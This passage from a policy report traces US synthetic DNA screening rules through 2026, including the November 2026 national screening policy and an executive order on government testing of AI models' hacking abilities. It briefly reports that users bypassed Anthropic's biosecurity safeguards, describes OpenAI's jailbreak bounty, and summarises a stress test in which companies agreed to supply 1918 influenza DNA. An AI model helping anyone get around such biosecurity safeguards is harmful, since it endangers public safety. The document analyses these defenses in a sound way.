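Specialists also disagreed about the effect of Trump's order. Epstein and colleagues write that it "rescinded" the framework. They found researchers unsure whether this brought the health department's voluntary 2023 guidance back into force, or whether the framework had already permanently replaced it. But the order does not use the word "rescind", and "revise or replace" more naturally means that the old text stands until a new one exists. On that reading, agencies could have kept enforcing the funding condition, although none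 is known to have done so.

OSTP missed both deadlines. The replacement was still pending in March 2026, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, published in May, also reported no update. In June, Epstein and colleagues had seen neither the new rules nor the strategy for private buyers. They suggested that NIH might impose the requirement itself. Because NIH pays for most federal life-science research, almost all companies would probably have met its standard. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen.

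An interim rule was possible. In June 2025 Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, set out the views of EBRC, the biology research consortium. The paper argues that the government can judge providers only on things it has defined and can measure. It compares three ways of checking them:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test, in which a provider screens a set of test sequences | Whether the provider can detect sequences of concern | Says nothing about how it handles real customers |
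| Audit of a provider's records | Every part of the process, including record-keeping and cybersecurity | Needs access to private records, and relies on their accuracy |
| Stress test, in which a third party places real orders | How the provider behaves in practice | Hard to arrange, and needs assurances from the FBI |

Only the test of sequence screening was nearly ready. EBRC therefore recommended that from January 2026 federally funded researchers buy only from providers whose sequence screening had passed an outside test. For everything else, such as customer checks, it recommended accepting a provider's signed declaration until a test existed. EBRC was also running its own stress test of providers, a job Biden had given to the Department of Homeland Security.

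It is unclear how much harm the gap did. Members of the industry consortium IGSC had tightened their common protocol in September 2024 and had commercial reasons to keep screening. But there was already some evidence that voluntary screening could fail. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of them belonged to IGSC. The consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT, and said its members had screened correctly. The consortium may be right on both points, but the test does not show how the companies would have treated an unknown customer.

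### The deadline of 13 October 2026

Trump's order did not change the 2024 framework's own timetable. The stricter stage, including the shorter 50-letter window, was still due on 13 October 2026.

Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) treated the stricter standard as still due in an article for lawyers. He noted that the government had promised guidance on applying it but had not issued any. A provider that read both his article and the health department's notice could reasonably have concluded either that it had less than two weeks to change its software or that it had nothing to do.

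The deadline then passed, apparently without an announcement. No agency is known to have enforced the stricter rules, postponed them or told providers that they no longer applied. The Department of Energy had written the same date into its 2024 grant instructions, so some of its grant holders may have been contractually required to buy from companies that met a standard nobody had explained. The White House replaced the framework with a screening policy on 5 November, so the stricter rules were in force for 23 days at most.

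### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Trump's May 2025 order also required OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research by 2 September 2025. The new version, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, about ten months late.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers AI only when someone plans to make what the AI helped design. For example, it applies if a team uses an AI model to design a change to a virus and plans to create the altered virus, and the result would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit the design work, or the development of software that could propose new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved.

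Like DNA screening, this draws the line between a computer file and a physical molecule. This is practical because officials can inspect a laboratory more easily than they can review every calculation, and most computer designs are never made. The disadvantage is that a model or a published design can reach people whose laboratories no American agency oversees.

### A model review based on hacking

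On 2 June 2026, Trump returned to the issue of testing AI models by signing Executive Order 14409. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping America's lead in AI.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary agreement for developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead work on the test. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

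The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these tasks resemble those in the 2023 order. The differences matter more for CBRN weapons. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, depended on how much computing a developer used, and covered the results of any tests on biological weapons. Trump's review is voluntary and depends on a model's hacking ability. It gives officials the model itself, but the order does not direct them to look for weapons knowledge.

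Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, generally welcomed the order. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman argues that the definition of a covered model should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so that the government catches other dangers before they materialize. O'Brien wants the definition to include models that companies use only internally, since developers often run their most capable systems in-house long before releasing them.

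The administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. No similar action over biological or chemical risks is known. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had bypassed the biosecurity safeguards on its models, including those meant to block users in certain regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm.

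## The national DNA screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which replaced the 2024 framework, as Trump had ordered eighteen months earlier. It keeps the basic idea of Biden's order, that anyone who accepts federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from an approved seller. Sellers in effect approved themselves under the 2024 framework by signing a statement, but under the new policy one federal agency tests their screening and another publishes the list of approved sellers.

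### Screeners and suppliers

Under the policy, a "Screener" examines ordered sequences for signs of danger, and an "Adherent Supplier" sells synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop synthesizers and meets the government's conditions. NIST writes the standards for Screeners and checks each Screener against them. The health department (HHS), working with the Agriculture Department, keeps the public list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from an organization that trains university research staff.

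The main conditions for getting on the list are that the supplier must:

- submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) to a verified screener;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

CITI Program notes that DNA makers, machine manufacturers and outside vendors can meet these conditions jointly. A small DNA company could presumably hire a verified screener instead of getting its own software verified. It would still need somebody to question customers, which software cannot do.

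NIST also takes over defining sequences of concern. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will maintain the list of these sequences and the algorithm for recognizing them. Until now, each developer of screening software has decided for itself what to flag, and the tools have often disagreed. NIST could start from the rules that the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium began adopting in 2025, but their first version did not cover most of the dangerous bacteria and fungi, so many hard decisions remain.

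NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers, a tougher exercise than the monthly test it already runs. It may have to rearrange its partnerships to do this fairly, because it will be judging its own partners if IBBIS and SecureDNA, which help run the monthly test, apply to have their screening tools verified.

### The same order under the new rules

Suppose the microbiologist who ordered a 1,200-letter piece of a regulated crop bacterium in April 2025 orders it again in November 2027. She can now find the seller on the HHS list instead of looking for a company's signed statement. The seller confirms her identity and submits the sequence to a screener, which finds the match and reports the flagged order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The seller asks about her work and makes its own report if it still has doubts. If she satisfies the seller, it ships the DNA as before and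 keeps the record until at least November 2035.

If a laboratory has its own new benchtop synthesizer, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. NTI says the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, which should help laboratories that keep their equipment off the internet. The 2024 framework had also planned for machines to screen sequences from October 2026, but it let manufacturers decide whether their own screening was good enough.

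### Direct reports to the authorities

The framework asked providers to report orders they had refused. Under the new policy, the screener reports flagged orders directly, without waiting for the seller's decision. NTI considers this a strength, partly because NIST will standardize the timelines and procedures, which had varied widely between companies.

One advantage is that a federal office could see flagged orders from many sellers at once, which no single company can do.

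The disadvantage of direct reporting is that many reports would be about innocent people. In the earlier example of 10,000 sequences a month, the tool with the most false alarms would flag more than 400. Nearly all would come from legitimate researchers, and the reports could put details of their unpublished work into government files. NIST could reduce the number of these reports by defining a reportable flag narrowly, for example by letting a human reviewer dismiss obvious false alarms first, but that would restore some of the discretion that direct reporting is meant to remove.

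### Full force in October 2027

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article that relays a report in *Science*. Counting from the day of release, the last stage begins on 11 October 2027. The 2024 framework would have required screening down to 50 letters from 13 October 2026, so the replacement has in effect postponed the shorter limit by about a year.

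In the framework, 50 letters was the length of the screening window, but accounts of the new policy describe it as the minimum length of an order that a supplier must submit for screening. NIST's standards will presumably set the shortest dangerous stretch the software must catch within a longer order.

The policy replaces the 2024 framework, but it supersedes the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance only once it is fully in force, according to CITI Program. This suggests that the White House considered the guidance still valid, which researchers had been unsure about since May 2025. DNA companies therefore still have voluntary guidance to follow until the binding rules take effect.

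NIST is under the most time pressure. Buyers cannot comply until HHS has a list of suppliers, and HHS cannot list a supplier until there are verified screeners for the supplier to use. NIST held its first industry workshop in April 2024 and took about thirteen months from then to produce a public test set of 200-letter sequences. In October 2026 it was still working on one for 50-letter sequences. It has about eleven months to finish that work, write the standards and verify the screeners.

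### Penalties

The policy uses the penalties in Trump's order of May 2025, which range from immediate loss of funding to holding a whole institution responsible for one researcher's violation. Under the 2024 framework, Rutgers had told its staff that the scientist in charge of a project and the holders of synthesizers were responsible for complying. Universities will now have a strong reason to check purchases centrally, including those researchers make with university credit cards.

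The policy also makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The act applies to people who knowingly submit false claims or recklessly disregard whether they are true, so an honest mistake by a purchasing clerk should not create liability. A defendant can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. An employee who knew that a laboratory was buying from an unlisted seller while the university certified compliance would therefore have a financial reason to report it.

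The consequences for a dishonest supplier are less clear. The obvious sanction is to remove it from the HHS list, and it would then lose its federally funded customers. The False Claims Act also covers anyone who causes somebody else to make a false claim, so a company that lied to get on the list might be liable for its customers' claims, though the government would have to persuade a court of that.

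### What comes from the 2023 order and what is new

The policy takes its legal authority from Trump's May 2025 order, so it does not depend on section 4.4(b) of the revoked 2023 order, though many of its features began there.

| Feature | 2024 framework | 2026 policy | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers using federal life-science money | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding | Section 4.4(b)(iii) |
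| Who verifies screening | The provider, by signed statement | NIST verifies screeners, and HHS lists suppliers | Section 4.4(b)(ii) asked NIST for testing or certification methods, for voluntary use. The public list is new |
| Length | 200-letter window, 50 from 13 October 2026 | Orders of 50 letters or more | HHS guidance of 2023. Section 4.4(b) set no length |
| Customer checks | Identity of every customer, and legitimacy of those ordering sequences of concern | Identity checks, with reports of unresolved concerns | Section 4.4(b)(i) |
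| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on the buyer, with screening by the machine from October 2026 | The machine refuses jobs that no verified screener has authorized | Section 4.4(b) did not mention them. Outside authorization is new |
| Reports to the authorities | Provider reports refused orders | Screener also reports flagged orders directly | Reporting comes from section 4.4(b)(i). The screener's role is new |
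| Stress tests | None | NIST red-teams screeners and suppliers | Section 4.4(b)(iv) gave the job to Homeland Security |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years | HHS guidance of 2010 and the industry protocol |
| Penalties | None of its own for a false statement | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act | New, from the May 2025 order |

The funding condition is the part of the policy most clearly carried over from the 2023 order. Science Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quoted a 2023 White House explanation that the condition would create "powerful incentives" for screening. The article also said that customer checks might lead to stricter vetting of scientists around the world, because American companies sell DNA abroad.

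The new policy may apply to more purchases than the framework did. The Congressional Research Service describes it as requiring all recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. Read literally, that includes purchases a grant-funded laboratory makes with private money, which the framework did not clearly include or exclude. Agencies will have to confirm this in their grant terms.

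The rules for synthesizers have changed the most. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) lists what the framework required of companies that make them, including reporting suspicious attempts to buy one. Apart from a duty to protect information, these requirements mostly concerned the manufacturer's dealings with its customers. The new policy requires the machine itself to rely on an outside check every time somebody uses it, except during limited offline use.

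### What the policy asks of AI developers

The policy imposes almost no direct requirements on AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House considered the combined effects of AI and biology but placed the duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools or the AI models behind them. A university group that builds a protein model with a federal grant must buy the DNA for its experiments from a listed supplier, but the policy does not require the group to test the model for dangerous abilities or disclose that it exists.

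A supplier receives the same kind of order whether a scientist, a chatbot or a design tool wrote the sequence, so screening at the supplier can work without any information about the model. Screening fails if the software cannot recognize what the model designed, so the policy's value against AI misuse depends heavily on whether NIST verifies screeners with AI-designed sequences. NTI wants Congress to authorize such tests.

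Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, raises a different AI problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, unless developers improve the procedures. The organization is working on better software, but says it would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it much less reliable than people had hoped. This is notable because all three strongly support the policy, and Tessa Alexanian spent several years building an open-source screening tool.

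AI companies still decide for themselves how to prevent biological misuse of their models. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI also offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards that works across different questions. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require the leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency. Neither federal law nor the screening policy requires this.

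### Support and objections

The policy drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to *Science*'s summary of its report, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told the magazine that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse. Monrad and colleagues call it a "big step". Most of their reservations concern who and what the rules leave out.

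Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding may buy from any supplier. NTI quotes a passage saying that agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no mechanism for achieving this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

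The public list of suppliers may make this gap easier to find. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave malicious buyers unsure which companies might let an order through. Federally funded scientists need the HHS list to follow the rules, but anyone can use it to see which sellers are missing. The list is an imperfect guide to weak screening, because some of the missing sellers may screen carefully but not have applied. Still, publishing it conflicts with keeping malicious buyers unsure, and a rule that covered every seller would remove most of that conflict.

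Esvelt told *Science* that the 50-letter minimum lets someone obtain a dangerous sequence by ordering small pieces from different companies. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and their organization supports work on screening much shorter ones. Direct reporting helps only when a screener flags an order, so orders below the minimum would not be reported. Lowering the minimum further would catch more of them but would also cause more false alarms.

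The rule on benchtop synthesizers applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many older ones remain in laboratories, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. The 2024 framework had tried to cover the older machines through its limits on chemical sales. Monrad and colleagues consider secure synthesizers necessary to their goals but know of nobody working full-time on securing them.

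NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", according to NTI. Endy said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain. Esvelt expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions, whose offices are often small.

Gronvall's broader objection is that screening addresses only one way of making a dangerous pathogen, since scientists can alter existing DNA instead of ordering it made from scratch. She also noted that the policy applies only in the United States. 王 reports that she considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, whether natural or deliberate. These measures would limit the damage when prevention fails.

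The policy may have more influence abroad than its legal scope suggests. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, which Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published before the policy came out, argues that American conditions on market access could spread screening to other countries through commercial incentives, without a treaty. A German DNA company that wants to sell to American grant holders would have to meet the same conditions as an American one. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, so one company could also have to follow several sets of rules. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members come from several countries, has not yet decided how to fit the American policy into its common protocol.

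### Attempts to cover private buyers

Requiring screening for everyone who buys DNA would take an act of Congress. An open letter of 3 June 2026 called on lawmakers to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic nucleic acids and for the equipment that makes them, and its title also mentions record-keeping. The signatories included life scientists, national security specialists and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). They also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

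The two industries had different reasons to sign. A DNA company that already screens would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on its cheaper competitors. The AI executives supported a duty that would fall on other companies. Their support is still evidence that the people selling the most capable models did not want to depend on the models' safeguards alone.

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers:

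- **S. 3741**, the Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. It would create a system for certifying them, with audits and adversarial tests, and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to the opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.
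- **H.R. 10197**, a House bill of 31 August 2026, is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a website that tracks legislation. The phrase refers to Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade, which does not depend on whether the buyer has a federal grant. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

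NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills. The combined law would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners. A statute would also last longer than the present policy, which the government must review at least every four years and a future president could change at any time.

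Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will expire when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which would have to start again with new bills. Even if a law passed in March 2027, Commerce's rules could arrive as late as March 2028, five months after the policy for federally funded buyers takes full effect. Hopkins says the main obstacles include congressional gridlock and the risk that established companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. That risk is worth watching because the large DNA companies support the legislation and NIST will need their technical help to write the standards.
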